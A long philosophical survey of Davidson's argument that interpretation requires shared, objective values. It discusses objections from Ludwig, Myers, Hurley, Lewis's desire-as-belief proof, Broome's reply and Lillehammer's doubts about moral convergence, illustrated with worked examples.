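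Davidson supports the claim that value judgements can be true or false with an argument about the word "and". Someone might say "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will." We ordinarily explain "and" by saying that the whole sentence is true if and only if both parts are. If the first part could be neither true nor false, we would need a different explanation, and Davidson thinks nobody has found a good one. But this argument shows only that value judgements can be true or false, not that any are true. The philosopher John Mackie agreed that they claim to describe the world, but concluded that they are all false because he thought the world contained no values for them to describe. To show that many of them are true, Davidson has to rely on what causes them.

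### Ludwig's objection: wanting rain in a drought

Ludwig objects that desires are not connected to their causes in the way beliefs are. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is mistaken if it does not, whereas a desire leads us to make the world fit it and is only unsatisfied if the world does not fit. The interpreter could work out what "Pelu" meant because the cook held it true when it was raining, but her desires do not normally occur when what she wants is happening.

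Suppose the wells are dry and someone wants it to rain. Her desire is strongest after weeks of sunshine and disappears during a downpour. If an interpreter matched her desires to their causes, as he does with her beliefs, he would conclude that she wanted a drought.

Even when a desire seems closer to its cause than this one, we can learn from the cause only what the desire concerns, not what the person wants to happen. Davidson mentions a loud noise, which makes us believe that there is a noise and also want it to stop. The noise causes that desire, but its stopping does not. If the cook and the interpreter hear a neighbour practising the trumpet, she might want him to stop and the interpreter might want him to go on, although the same sound has caused both desires.

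Ludwig says that in practice we discover desires indirectly, by looking for ones that would make sense of what people do, given what they believe. If the cook looks up at the clouds and puts buckets under the gutter, the interpreter can conclude that she is hoping for rain. To do this he has to share many of her beliefs, such as that clouds bring rain and gutters carry water, and assume that she is reasonably consistent. But he does not have to want rain himself, and may even be hoping for sun.

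The argument for shared beliefs therefore has no direct counterpart for desires. Two people need common beliefs to identify what one of them wants and the other does not. Once they have identified it, Ludwig sees nothing in the method that requires them to share other values, or that would make their values converge if both knew all the facts.

As Davidson could point out, behaviour and consistency leave too much open. They do not exclude the account on which the cook invites her friends to dinner hoping they will be ill, so the interpreter has to assume something about what she wants. But the assumption can be weaker than Davidson's. Lewis's requirement that her desires be reasonable excludes such accounts without requiring the interpreter to share the desires it allows. Similarly, the interpreter can reject "The soup has burnt" as a reading of the cook's sentence because people rarely have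 reason to want burnt soup, whatever he wants for his own dinner.

Ludwig's objection therefore weakens the argument from causes more than it weakens the idea that an interpreter must limit what he attributes. It removes Davidson's reason for thinking that the limit is shared and correct values.

### Moving the argument to normative beliefs

Myers tries to avoid the objection by applying the argument to normative beliefs instead of desires. Suppose a child burns his hand on the stove, and the cook believes there is reason to hold it under cold water. This is a belief, so it can be right or wrong, and something in the kitchen caused it. The interpreter can see the burn too, and he also thinks there is reason to use cold water, so he can apparently match her belief to its cause, as he did with "Pelu". The reply also helps with the drought example. The interpreter on holiday may want another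 week of sun, but he can agree with the cook that there is good reason to hope for rain.

For this to work, normative beliefs must do more than express desires. If the cook's judgement about the water only expressed a wish to help the child, an interpreter would have to identify it through that wish, and Ludwig's objection would apply again. Normative beliefs must also have some effect on what people are motivated to do, or it would be hard to see why they are beliefs about reasons for acting. Myers holds that people's desires typically depend on their normative beliefs taken as a whole, but Ludwig disputes this.

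Even if Myers is right about this, his argument requires normative beliefs to have the right kind of cause. Rain causes the belief that it is raining. The burn causes the cook to believe that the child has a burn, but that is not the same as believing that there is reason to do something about it. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers accepts that triangulation applies to normative beliefs only if they answer to properties that are both normative and causal. The fact that the burn gives the cook a reason must itself help to explain why she thinks she has one. Myers believes that Davidson had good grounds to accept such properties as part of the natural world, even though we cannot reduce them to properties of other kinds.

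Simon Blackburn, whom Davidson discusses, denied that values could explain anything. The burn, the child's pain and the cook's concern for him seem enough to explain why she thinks she should fetch water. Adding that there really is a reason to fetch it does not seem to improve the explanation. Davidson replies by comparing values to colours. A leaf's colour depends entirely on its physical properties, yet we can use it to explain things that we could not explain in the language of physics. So the fact that values depend on other features of things does not show that they explain nothing.

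The comparison with colour shows that reasons might explain people's normative beliefs, but not that they do. We can paint a wooden door and a metal gate the same shade of green and find that people call both green. A similar test of the claim about reasons would need people who judged correctly even though their feelings, interests and upbringing all inclined them to judge otherwise. A defender of Myers might mention slave owners who came to think slavery wrong and freed their slaves at great personal loss. A critic could reply that these owners had begun to sympathise with the slaves, and that their sympathy explains the change just as well.

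Davidson also probably would not have wanted normative properties to play this causal role. He agrees with Blackburn that insisting that values are real adds nothing to an account of them. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, takes him to think that our desires do not get their content from anything distinctively evaluative in the world. On this reading, the real values are just the ordinary features of things that people are correct to value. The burn and the pain could then cause the cook's belief without any further, normative cause. Lillehammer also thinks that the argument could at most establish agreement on a limited range of basic values.

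Ludwig makes a further objection, which would apply even if normative beliefs did not express desires. We think it is wrong to stick pins in people because it harms them and because we accept a principle against causing needless harm. We respond to the pinprick and the harm, and infer from the principle that the act is wrong. An interpreter might therefore identify someone's concept of wrongness by how it guides her behaviour, rather than by any property that causes her to apply it. She could then apply the concept according to principles quite different from the interpreter's, and he could understand her without thinking that most of her judgements were true.

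Myers therefore has to show that causes determine what normative beliefs are about, not only that such beliefs have causes. His most promising cases are ones like the child's burn, where people see that there is reason to help without first consulting a principle. But almost everyone dislikes pain and feels sorry for an injured child, which could also explain their agreement. An interpreter in the kitchen would see the cook do and say the same things whichever explanation was true.

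## Do desires depend on judgements about reasons?

For his version of the argument, Myers needs normative beliefs that can be true or false and that also affect what people are motivated to do. Many philosophers doubt that any state of mind can meet both requirements. Suppose the cook judges that she ought to visit a sick friend. Three claims about her judgement are plausible:

- **Objectivity:** Her judgement is a belief, and its truth does not depend on who makes it.
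- **Internalism:** If she is sincere, she must have some motivation to go.
- **The Humean theory of motivation:** Beliefs alone never move anyone to act. People also need a desire, and desires are not beliefs.

The Humean theory is named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. The three claims look inconsistent when taken together. Someone can believe that it is raining without minding whether she gets wet. If the cook's judgement is just another belief, it seems she could make it without wanting to go, which internalism rules out. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), the philosopher Michael Smith still regards this as the central problem of metaethics, thirty years after he wrote a book about it.

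Philosophers usually give up one of the claims. Non-cognitivists give up objectivity, holding that the cook's judgement expresses a desire or some similar attitude. Externalists give up internalism, since someone who is badly depressed may sincerely judge that she ought to see her friend and feel no inclination to go. Others reject the Humean theory of motivation, including the "besire" theorists mentioned in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, who believe that some states are both beliefs and desires.

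People often do things they don't want to do, which might make the Humean theory of motivation seem obviously false. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives the examples of getting out of bed and doing household chores. Humeans can reply that they use "desire" for any state that moves people to act, including the sense of duty that gets someone out of bed. It is hard to deny that action requires a desire in this broad sense. The dispute is then about whether such a state could be a belief.

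Myers thinks we can keep all three claims if we give up the Humean theory of pro-attitudes, which holds that a desire is fundamentally a disposition to do what one believes will bring about its object. In *Desires and Normative Truths* (2012, summarised by York University), he argues that there can be truths about what people have reason to do only if the states that motivate them can be correct or incorrect. A mere disposition to bring something about seems to be neither. But if people's desires depend on their beliefs about reasons, a desire can be incorrect because the beliefs behind it are false. The cook's judgement can then be a belief and still be connected with motivation, because her desires respond to it. This connection is looser than the internalism stated above requires, since it has exceptions, such as the smoker who acts against her better judgement.

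Smith tried to keep all three claims in another way. In *The Moral Problem*, he proposed that something is desirable in itself if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. We can criticise someone's desires, for example, for failing to fit together or for being oddly specific. But people's desires could survive such criticism and still differ greatly, so Smith also required that everyone end up with the same basic desires. He now thinks this approach fails, and looks to the nature of agency for a better one.

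### The man who turns on radios

In a 1993 essay, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who seems to fit the Humean theory of pro-attitudes perfectly. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He does not do this to hear music, the news or anything else, or because silence bothers him. Quinn argued that the man's disposition does not give him even a weak reason to turn on radios.

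This conclusion is about reasons, and one could accept it while insisting that the man does want the radios on. But many people who hear about him doubt that he wants anything. He is puzzling in the same way as Anscombe's speaker, who asked for a saucer of mud but could not say what she saw in it. We know exactly how Quinn's man is disposed to act, so if a desire were only a disposition of this kind, it is not clear why he would still puzzle us.

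A Humean can reply that Quinn's description leaves out too much. If all the man does is reach for the switch when he passes a silent radio, he is like someone with a tic. Suppose instead that he carries spare batteries, finds out when his neighbours will be away, and misses lunch to get into a locked radio shop. This planning and sacrifice make it more natural to say that he wants the radios on, however odd that is. Perhaps he also feels uneasy until they are playing. The Humean can add all this without supposing that the man thinks it good for radios to be on.

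Myers does not need to deny that the man has a desire. Davidson mentions someone who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in to it, that it would be worth doing. Davidson counts such yens as pro-attitudes. Myers readily agrees, because his claim is that a person's pro-attitudes, taken together as a system, aim to get it right about what there is reason to do. A man can have a yen that is not sensitive to his normative beliefs if most of his desires are. Similarly, a shopkeeper's accounts can contain an entry unrelated to her sales, but if every entry were like that, the accounts would not be a record of her sales.

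So the radio man counts only against the view that a disposition is enough for a desire, and not decisively. Myers needs to show that ordinary desires depend on judgements about reasons, so he turns to the example of a more familiar sort of person.

### Winning at chess

Myers attacks a simple version of the Humean theory, on which someone who wants to win at chess is disposed to do whatever she believes will increase her chances of winning. Playing only beginners would increase them, but she may have no inclination to do this. A Humean might answer that her desire was misdescribed, and that she wants to beat credible opponents. But she could improve her chances against credible opponents by unnerving them, perhaps by humming while they think. If she is not disposed to do that either, the Humean can say that another desire stops her, such as a desire to keep her reputation for fair play.

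Myers thinks this last answer may not be true of her. A player who would like to hum but worries about her reputation is resisting a temptation, but the woman he has in mind is not tempted. She believes it is good to develop the skills needed to beat credible opponents, and without this belief she would not want to play at all. Unnerving people does not require those skills. Myers asks, in a passage Ludwig quotes, why she would be "even the least bit disposed" to try it.

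Myers concludes that a desire to win typically disposes people to act only in ways they think will fit their reasons for trying to win. He calls this view of desire holistic. He claims that people's desires generally depend on their normative beliefs considered as a whole, but he allows exceptions in which a desire and a normative belief do not match. A man may think there is good reason to learn Welsh and have no wish to, and the smoker may still want the cigarette she thinks she should not have.

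### What is unnerving an opponent worth?

Ludwig agrees that the simple version of the Humean theory is false, but he doubts that any modern philosopher of action would accept it. Many desires, such as the cook's desire for rain, are not desires to do anything. People also have many competing desires. Ludwig therefore prefers a Humean theory in which each desire has a weight, and what a person intends to do depends on the expected utility of her options.

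We can illustrate his answer to the chess example with some numbers.

| | Worth to her | Chance if she plays fair | Chance if she unnerves her opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing her skills | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Winning | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Playing fair has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, and humming to unnerve her opponent has one of 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. So she plays fair, although she would be more likely to win by humming. Ludwig says that to have a disposition to act is to have an intention to act, and a rational player with these desires will not intend to unnerve anyone. He treats her judgement that it is good to develop her skills as an expression of her desire to develop them. On this account, her normative belief does not itself influence what she wants.

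Myers replies that this only moves the problem. If we reserve "disposition" for intentions, he objects, Ludwig's player would still have to see something in favour of unnerving her opponent. In the example, the prospect of winning contributes 3.2 to the value of doing so, but Myers thinks it quite possible that she sees no value at all in unnerving her opponent.

The difference would show if she could not play fair. Suppose the only game she can get tonight is at a club where all the players try to distract each other, and staying at home has an expected utility of 0. Given the numbers above, she goes to the club and hums, whereas the woman Myers describes stays at home.

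A Humean can accommodate her by assigning different utilities. Suppose she wants to win only as a way of developing her skills, so that winning has no separate weight. If humming does nothing for her skills, humming has an expected utility of 0, and she has no more reason to go to the club than to stay at home. Myers accepts that this would explain why she isn't tempted, but he asks the same question about her desire to develop her skills. Suppose she could become a stronger player by taking a drug that destroyed her interest in everything but chess. She might see no reason at all to take it. The Humean could look for a further desire behind her desire for skill, but Myers doesn't see how Humeans could "outrun the worry forever".

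Humeans may have a simple reply. Perhaps the player wants to be skilful because she enjoys solving hard problems, and she does see some value in anything that would let her enjoy solving them, though other desires often outweigh this one. Such a person would not be strange. To show that she is not the normal case, Myers would have to show that people usually see no value at all in satisfying their most basic desires in ways that do not fit their reasons. Seeing no value in something is hard to distinguish from seeing so little that one never thinks about it, and harder still for an observer, because a player of either kind would refuse the drug.

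The two sides also disagree about how basic desires can change. According to Ludwig's Humean, people can reason their way into or out of a preference only by starting from other preferences. If an essay convinces the player that chess is a waste of a good mind, and she gradually stops wanting to be good at it, Myers can say that her desire followed her belief. The Humean will say that she already wanted to do something useful with her life, and that the essay showed her that chess wasn't useful.

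Myers recognises that he is in danger of arguing in a circle. He wants normative beliefs to be independent of desires so that Davidson's argument will apply to them, so he cannot defend their independence just by pointing out that it makes the argument apply. He tries to make the circle "as broad and as welcoming as possible" by showing that his view would also allow us to defend objective truths about reasons, and a theory of morality based on principles that no virtuous person could reasonably reject. These benefits may attract someone who already believes in objective reasons, but they should not persuade someone who turned to the interpretation argument to find out whether there are any.

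### Which theory did Davidson hold?

Davidson's writings do not settle the matter. Ludwig relies mainly on the essay "Intending" (1978), where Davidson says that a value judgement is the natural expression of a desire. For example, someone who wants to improve a stew could express this by saying that it is desirable to improve it. Myers points to an earlier essay on weakness of will, in which Davidson says that a judgement of value must be "reflected in" what a person wants. Myers thinks this suggests that the judgement comes first. He also cites Davidson's advice to interpret another person as "a lover of the good".

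They also disagree about Davidson's claim that a person's desires depend on one another, and not only on her beliefs. Myers thinks this dependence reflects the dependence among the normative beliefs behind those desires. Ludwig replies that a Humean can explain it without mentioning normative beliefs. On Ludwig's account, a rational person must rank one desire above another if the two conflict outright, and her preferences must be transitive. If she wants one thing and knows that she needs another to get it, she must want the other to that extent.

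These requirements leave people's desires much less closely connected than their beliefs. A reviewer of Myers and Verheggen's book *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* points out that if someone believes a cloud is passing over the sun, we can naturally attribute to her the belief that opaque objects can hide a source of light. But if she wants ice cream, we cannot conclude that she wants strawberry ice cream or an ice cream cake. The reviewer suggests that only desires that include a belief about what is valuable, and not passing fancies, could support Davidson's argument.

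Myers's best evidence that Davidson had a non-Humean theory is that Davidson applied triangulation to values. Davidson would have had no good reason to do this if he thought that value judgements only expressed desires, since desires do not match their causes in the way beliefs do. This shows that he needed a non-Humean theory, but he may have overlooked the difficulty and not had one.

### A judgement in every desire

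The philosopher Paul Hurley agrees with Myers that Davidson rejected the Humean theory of pro-attitudes, but he thinks Davidson replaced it with something closer to Anscombe's view that people must see what they want as good in some way. On Hurley's reading, each desire includes such a judgement. The cook's desire to improve the stew consists partly in judging that improving it would be desirable and partly in being disposed to do so.

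This would also reconcile the three claims about the cook's visit to her friend. Her desire to go includes a judgement, which can be true or false, and a disposition, which can move her. Beliefs are similar, since someone who believes that a jar holds sage takes this to be true and is also disposed to reach for the jar when she wants sage. Hurley can also explain why desires depend on one another. If asked what is desirable about a better stew, the cook can say that it would please her guests, and her judgement about the stew then rests on her judgement about pleasing them.

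Myers's main objection relies on Davidson's example of the man with a yen to drink paint. If every desire includes a judgement that its object is desirable, the man cannot have this yen while seeing nothing worthwhile in drinking paint. Hurley could reply that the man thinks drinking paint is desirable in one respect but not worth doing overall. Myers doubts that Davidson would have chosen such an extreme example to make that modest point. He takes Davidson to mean that people can have a pro-attitude without a corresponding normative belief, and vice versa. He allows that what Davidson meant and which view is right are both open to debate.

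Ordinary spite is at least as big a problem for Hurley as the paint. Bramble notes in *Evaluative Beliefs First* that many philosophers think people can want a friend to fail without thinking it would be good at all. Smith says that especially perverse people may even be moved by something they know counts against what they are doing. A man might smash a vase because its owner loves it, even though he knows that her love for it is a reason to leave it alone.

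A defender of Hurley can usually find something good that such people might see in what they want. The man who hopes that his friend will fail may think it would be a relief not to feel outdone. But the easier it is to find some way in which a thing seems good, the less it helps the interpretation argument that every desire involves seeing its object as good in some way. The envious man may be right that his friend's failure would be a relief, but he could still be wrong about what there is reason to want. Davidson's conclusion requires people to be largely right about how much such considerations matter, not just to notice them.

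Bramble defends a more radical view than Hurley's. He thinks each of us has only one basic desire, for things to go better rather than worse. All our other desires combine this one with a belief that something would be good in some way. On this view, Quinn's man wants the radios on only if he thinks it would be good in some way for them to be on.

Bramble's main evidence is that pleasure and pain are the first things people care about, and the only things most animals ever care about. He explains this by saying that pleasure is obviously good and pain is obviously bad. On this view, a cat with a sore paw must be at least hazily aware that something bad is happening. Bramble thinks this insight is basic enough for a cat to have without language. A Humean will find it simpler to say that the cat wants the pain to stop. Most of the facts about animals that Bramble mentions would then follow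 from what they find pleasant and painful, though he could fairly ask why they all want pleasure.

Hurley's reading would let an interpreter infer more from a single desire than Myers's would. Once he knew that the cook wants to improve the stew, he could conclude that she thinks doing so is desirable. If Myers is right, the interpreter can only presume this and has to check it against what else she wants and believes.

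### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

A simpler alternative to the Humean theory is that some desires are beliefs about what is good. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis considers an opponent who describes a case in which your department is choosing between two candidates for a job. You would much rather have one as a colleague, but you believe it would be better to appoint the other, so you vote for the other. The opponent says your belief moved you to act against your desires. Lewis counts any state that moves us as a desire, so he takes the opponent to mean that some desires are beliefs, or at least necessarily accompany beliefs. He then uses decision theory to argue that this view cannot be right.

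Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out his argument. According to the thesis that Lewis attacks, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. For every proposition A there is another proposition, which we can call G and read as "It would be good if A were true", such that

des(A) = P(G).

Since degrees of belief run from 0 to 1, we have to measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 as well. The scale also has to stay fixed as the person learns new things. (On the scale used earlier for Jeffrey's theory, anything she became certain of would move to 0.) Lewis published a short proof in 1996 that the equation cannot hold for every rational state of mind:

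1. Suppose the equation always holds, and the person learns that A is true. Her degree of belief in G becomes P(G given A), which is how likely she previously thought G on the assumption that A was true.
2. A's desirability does not change, because it was already an average over the ways in which A could be true. So des(A) = P(G given A).
3. Since des(A) is also equal to P(G), it follows that P(G given A) = P(G). In other words, learning that A is true can never make her more or less confident that A is good.
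4. But she could get evidence that changes P(G) without changing P(G given A). The equation would then be false.

Suppose Ruth is a candidate for the job, A is "Ruth gets the job" and G is "It would be good if Ruth got the job". One of her colleagues starts with the degrees of belief in the middle column.

| Possibility | Before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gets the job, and this is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
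| Ruth gets the job, and this is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ruth does not get it, but it would have been good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Ruth does not get it, and it would not have been good | 0.20 | 0 |

At first the colleague's degree of belief in G is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.6. Given that Ruth gets the job, it is 0.30/0.50, which is also 0.6, so the equation can hold. Then a committee member hints: "Either Ruth has got the job or it would have been good if she had." This excludes the last possibility, and the colleague divides her other degrees of belief by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. Her degree of belief in G is now 0.75, but given that Ruth gets the job it is still 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The thesis therefore implies that the colleague wants Ruth to get the job both to degree 0.75 and to degree 0.6.

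The figure of 0.6 seems right. The hint excluded only a case in which Ruth does not get the job, so it should not affect how much the colleague would welcome news that she got it. The hint is contrived, but one counterexample is enough to refute a thesis about every rational person.

### Expected goodness and shifting goodness

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, the economist and philosopher John Broome (1991) replies that opponents of Hume never needed to accept this thesis. They can say instead that a rational person wants something to the extent of its expected goodness. Suppose Ruth's appointment has a goodness of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. We calculate its expected goodness on the assumption that she gets the job, so it is 0.6 both before and after the hint, and the contradiction does not arise.

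Broome's thesis is also more plausible, because being sure that something is good differs from thinking it very good. Someone may be 99% sure that it would be good to have a biscuit and only 60% sure that it would be good to have an operation that could restore her sight. If her desire for each were as strong as her confidence that it would be good, she would want the biscuit more. But the biscuit might have a goodness of 1, and the operation a goodness of 100 if it works and −20 if it fails. The operation's expected goodness would then be 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, so on Broome's view she should want it far more. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend his thesis and a version of desire-as-belief that allows for more than two levels of goodness.

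Hájek and Pettit offer another response to Lewis's proof, which assumes that G is the same proposition before and after the hint. They suggest that what makes something good or right might depend partly on the person's own state of mind. For example, if the colleague uses "right" to mean "best in the light of what I now believe", the sentence "It is right to appoint Ruth" expresses a different proposition after the hint. Her degree of belief in the new proposition could be 0.6 even though her degree of belief in the old one has risen to 0.75.

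Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. We can nearly always find some proposition that she believes to degree 0.6, but this does not show that it is the proposition that Ruth's appointment would be objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply can be easy and still succeed, and that several serious theories make right and good depend on the agent's state of mind. Their reply is of limited use to anyone who wants the truth about reasons to be independent of what any one agent thinks. Such a person could still use it if they held that one objective standard requires different actions from people with different evidence.

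Other philosophers question the decision theory behind the proof. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's result but suggests that his opponents could avoid it by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would bring about. They could also say that the result applies only to impossibly idealised people, or that decision theory cannot express their view. Campbell (2017) argues in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that the proof is unsound because it depends on an assumption that conflicts with Lewis's own principles.

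Even if Lewis's argument succeeds, it does not refute Myers, who denies both that desires are beliefs and that any particular desire has to accompany a particular belief. He can allow that the colleague hardly wants Ruth's appointment even though she is 75% sure it would be good, provided that most of her desires are more responsive to her judgements. Hurley's reading is closer to the view Lewis attacks, because it makes a judgement part of every desire. But Hurley does not claim that the strength of a desire equals the person's confidence in that judgement, and Lewis's proof depends on this equality.

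Myers could use Broome's formula to describe how desires depend on normative beliefs. But Broome also recommends it to Humeans, who can accept it without changing their view of desire. Suppose the colleague wants Ruth to get the job exactly as much as she expects it to be good. Myers can explain her desire by her belief that it would be good, while a Humean can say that she calls it good because she wants it. To decide between them, we would need to know what would happen to her desire if she changed her mind about Ruth's merits while everything else she cared about stayed the same.

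## How much agreement about values does the argument establish?

If Myers is right about desires, and Davidson's argument works as well for normative beliefs as it does for beliefs about rain, then the cook is largely right about what there is reason to do. The significance of this conclusion depends on which normative matters she has to be right about. If they include justice and the wrongness of cruelty, the argument is a reply to anyone who doubts that there are moral truths. But if they include little more than not contradicting herself, people can accept the conclusion and still doubt that there are moral truths.

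### Agreement among the well informed

Davidson makes the larger claim in *The Objectivity of Values* that we should expect people's "enlightened" values to converge. These are the reasons they would have for valuing things, and for acting, if they had all the non-evaluative facts straight. For example, suppose the cook knows that the lime tree next to the school has a rotten trunk, and wants the village to cut it down. The interpreter doesn't know about the rot and wants to keep the tree. When he finds out, he will probably agree with her, because they both care more about the children than about the tree.

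People's values can converge even if they want different things for themselves. In an example from Lillehammer, Harry prefers ice cream and Andy prefers pickled eels, but they can agree that Andy should get the eels. Davidson also limits the claim to "basic" values. Lillehammer takes these to be the values that matter most for making sense of someone as an agent.

Logic is the clearest case. If a speaker accepts a compound sentence when, and only when, she accepts both its parts, an interpreter will translate the word that joins them as "and". That translation makes her a competent reasoner about "and", at least by his standards, so he could not later discover that she means "and" but has odd views about what follows from it. Davidson concludes that the more basic a norm is to understanding someone, the less sense it makes to say we disagree with her about it.

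Words like "unjust" are not so closely tied to making sense of people. For them Davidson relies on the argument he used about bravery, which Lillehammer calls the argument from criteria. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge that an act is unjust, someone must have the concept of injustice.
2. Having the concept means accepting the criteria for applying it, so two people who share the concept share the criteria.
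3. If they disagree about whether an act is unjust, at least one of them is wrong about whether it meets the criteria.
4. Anyone who is wrong about that is wrong about some non-evaluative fact.
5. So people who share the concept and know all the non-evaluative facts will agree.

Two football fans who disagree about whether a striker was offside usually accept the same rule, so one of them must be wrong about where the players were. If one fan is thinking of the rugby rule, they are not really disagreeing. Lillehammer notes that this argument does not rely on charity. Whether it succeeds therefore does not depend on whether Davidson is right about interpretation.

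Davidson accepts that some decisions are hard even when people agree on principles. A woman might promise to be at her friend's wedding and then find that her mother is dying on the same day. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot argued that the regret she will feel either way shows that both obligations are genuine. They concluded that one can't be objectively valid while the other is not. Davidson replies that her promise still counts even when something more pressing outweighs it. Her regret shows that she has given up something of value, which can happen even when she makes the right choice.

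Davidson also accepts that some questions have no answer. Michael Dummett asked whether a man was brave if he died without ever facing danger. Davidson suggests that there may be no truth about this, because we have never had to decide what to say about such people. He thinks the same may be true of very unusual moral problems.

### Objectivity without realism

Davidson defends the claim that value judgements are objective, meaning that their truth does not depend on who makes them. He distinguishes this from realism, the claim that values exist as part of the world, which he thinks is not worth arguing about. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who asks us to imagine one world with values built into it and another in which somebody has annihilated them. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the two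 worlds.

Mackie replied that all value judgements in the second world are false, so the difference matters to philosophy, though not to everyday life. Davidson answered that if they were all false, this ought to matter to everyone. Since Hare and Mackie agree that the difference doesn't matter to everyday life, Davidson concluded that it doesn't matter to philosophy either.

This conclusion does not follow. We could also imagine two worlds in which people say the same prayers with the same devotion, though only one of the worlds contains a god. Their devotion would show only that people can care about something without knowing whether it exists, not that the god's existence made no difference.

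Davidson is more persuasive when he explains what objectivity does require. David Wiggins and John McDowell had defended the objectivity of values by comparing them to colours, which they thought we could understand only in terms of how creatures like us see things. Davidson thinks a postbox would be red even if nobody could see its colour. He thinks judgements about colour are objective because the same property tends to cause the same belief in different observers, and because we assume there is an explanation when observers differ. He holds that judgements about moral values are objective for the same reasons.

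Some of Davidson's followers call themselves realists. *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism* (Register 2006) defines moral realism as the view that some moral utterances are true or false and that some of those are true. Davidson is a realist in this sense. Myers needs a stronger realism, because his version of the argument requires facts about reasons to help cause people's beliefs about them. Davidson's own version relies instead on different people's values converging, so it matters how far they would converge.

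### Arguing about justice

Lillehammer argues that well-informed people who share a concept could still disagree about how to apply it, for three reasons.

People who share criteria and agree on the facts can still disagree about values, because the criteria may themselves be evaluative. For example, whether to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good. Two people might both know that the compliment will make him more confident and a little vainer, but disagree about whether that is good for him. Criteria can also conflict. Suppose two villagers are dividing the water from a well, and both think a just division depends on how much each family needs and how much work it did on the well. One family has six children, and another did most of the digging. The villagers know the number of children and the hours of work, but their shared criteria don't settle how to weigh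 one against the other.

The second reason is that people have to extend concepts to new cases. The villagers learned what "just" means by sharing things among people they knew. Now they find an underground lake that will not refill for a thousand years, and they have to decide how much to leave for people who do not exist yet. One villager thinks descendants should count as much as neighbours, while another thinks nobody can have a claim before being born. Either view could fit everything the two have said about justice so far.

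Davidson can treat the lake as another unusual case without an answer. But Lillehammer points out that many disputed questions about justice are common. People have to decide about income tax and abortion all the time, and intelligent people still disagree about which of the many proposed criteria to accept.

His third reason is that people can disagree about the criteria themselves. One villager might think any division of property is just if it results from free exchanges, while another thinks a just division must meet everyone's needs. They can still both be talking about justice if they agree on enough else, such as that theft is usually unjust and that judges should not take bribes. But they might never agree about taxes, even if they knew all the same facts.

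Davidson could say that such people have different concepts, so they do not really disagree about what is just. Lillehammer thinks the villagers would then disagree about whose concept to follow, because they still have to set a tax. Similarly, the two football fans could stop arguing about offside once they realised they had different games in mind, but they would still have to choose a game if they wanted to play each other.

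Lillehammer concludes that Davidson has shown convergence only on fairly basic values, and that the best candidates are formal ones. Davidson's examples include being consistent, considering all one's evidence, and doing what one judges best given all one's reasons. Davidson concedes that ideas of fairness and justice have no "favoured role" when we work out what people think and want.

Charity requires an interpreter to share many values with anyone he understands, but it does not follow that there is any one value that everybody shares. Suppose there are ten values and ten people, and each person lacks a different value. Any two people then have eight values in common, which may be enough for them to understand each other, but no value is common to all ten people. Lillehammer thinks that even Anscombe's lover of mud might be intelligible if the rest of her attitudes were coherent and mostly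 suited to the world around her.

He argues that values would still be less objective than ordinary facts, though he does not claim that every moral question lacks an answer. Perhaps nobody could disagree about torturing children for fun without misunderstanding something. But there is a definite number of trout in a lake even though people can understand each other without agreeing on it, and Davidson's argument gives us no similar reason to think that there is a right answer about income tax.

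### Reasons to care about other people

Myers concluded in a 1995 paper, according to York University's summary, that even a value everyone shares need not be a moral one. He argued that Davidson's conception of desire does not support the view that people's reasons depend mainly on what morality demands of them. He held that it shows that some values must be objective and universal, but not that any must be agent-neutral.

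An agent-neutral value gives everyone the same aim. If relief from toothache has agent-neutral value, everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's toothache. If its value is only agent-relative, each person has a reason to relieve her own. The agent-relative claim is still universal, because it applies to everyone, and it can also be objective.

We can imagine a village where people believe only the second claim. When one of them has a toothache and goes to the dentist, his neighbours understand why, because they would do the same. It does not occur to them that his pain gives them a reason to do anything. An interpreter who thought as they do could understand them easily, and would find that they were right about their reasons. So Davidson's argument could succeed but establish only objective truths about reasons that do not require anyone to help a stranger.

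The child with the burnt hand seems to be a better case for morality, because the cook and the interpreter both think there is reason to help him. But they could agree because they think adults have a reason to look after children in their care. That would be another agent-relative value, and it would give them no reason to help a child in another country.

### Understanding a morality one rejects

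Anthropologists often say that they understand a people's moral outlook and believe that most of it is false. If Davidson is right, they have either misunderstood the people or underestimated their own agreement with them. As an encouraging example, he cites Charles Darwin, who thought the language of the people he met in Patagonia was a series of grunts. In the 1880s the missionary Thomas Bridges found that it had a complex structure and an unexpectedly large vocabulary.

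Other cases are harder to attribute to poor translation. The philosopher Richard Brandt reported that Hopi children in Arizona played so roughly with the birds they caught that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. He could not find any belief about birds, such as that they feel no pain, that would explain this. Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), is sceptical of attempts to show that a moral disagreement is this fundamental, because outsiders have such difficulty knowing what a practice means to the people who engage in it.

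Her caution is sensible, and it helps Davidson. But if we may always assume an undiscovered difference in belief, no discovery could count against convergence. The claim would then be Davidson's proposal for how to describe disagreements, not a prediction about what fieldworkers will find.

Gopal Sreenivasan defends the anthropologists in *Understanding Alien Morals* (2001). He considers words that both describe and evaluate, such as "courageous". Suppose a people call a man "torvan" if he has avenged an insult with violence and deserves admiration for it. An interpreter who thinks nobody deserves admiration for revenge can know exactly what would make "He is torvan" true and still believe every such sentence is false. Sreenivasan argues that a language could contain a significant number of words like this, and that an interpreter could understand them all without accepting what their users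 say.

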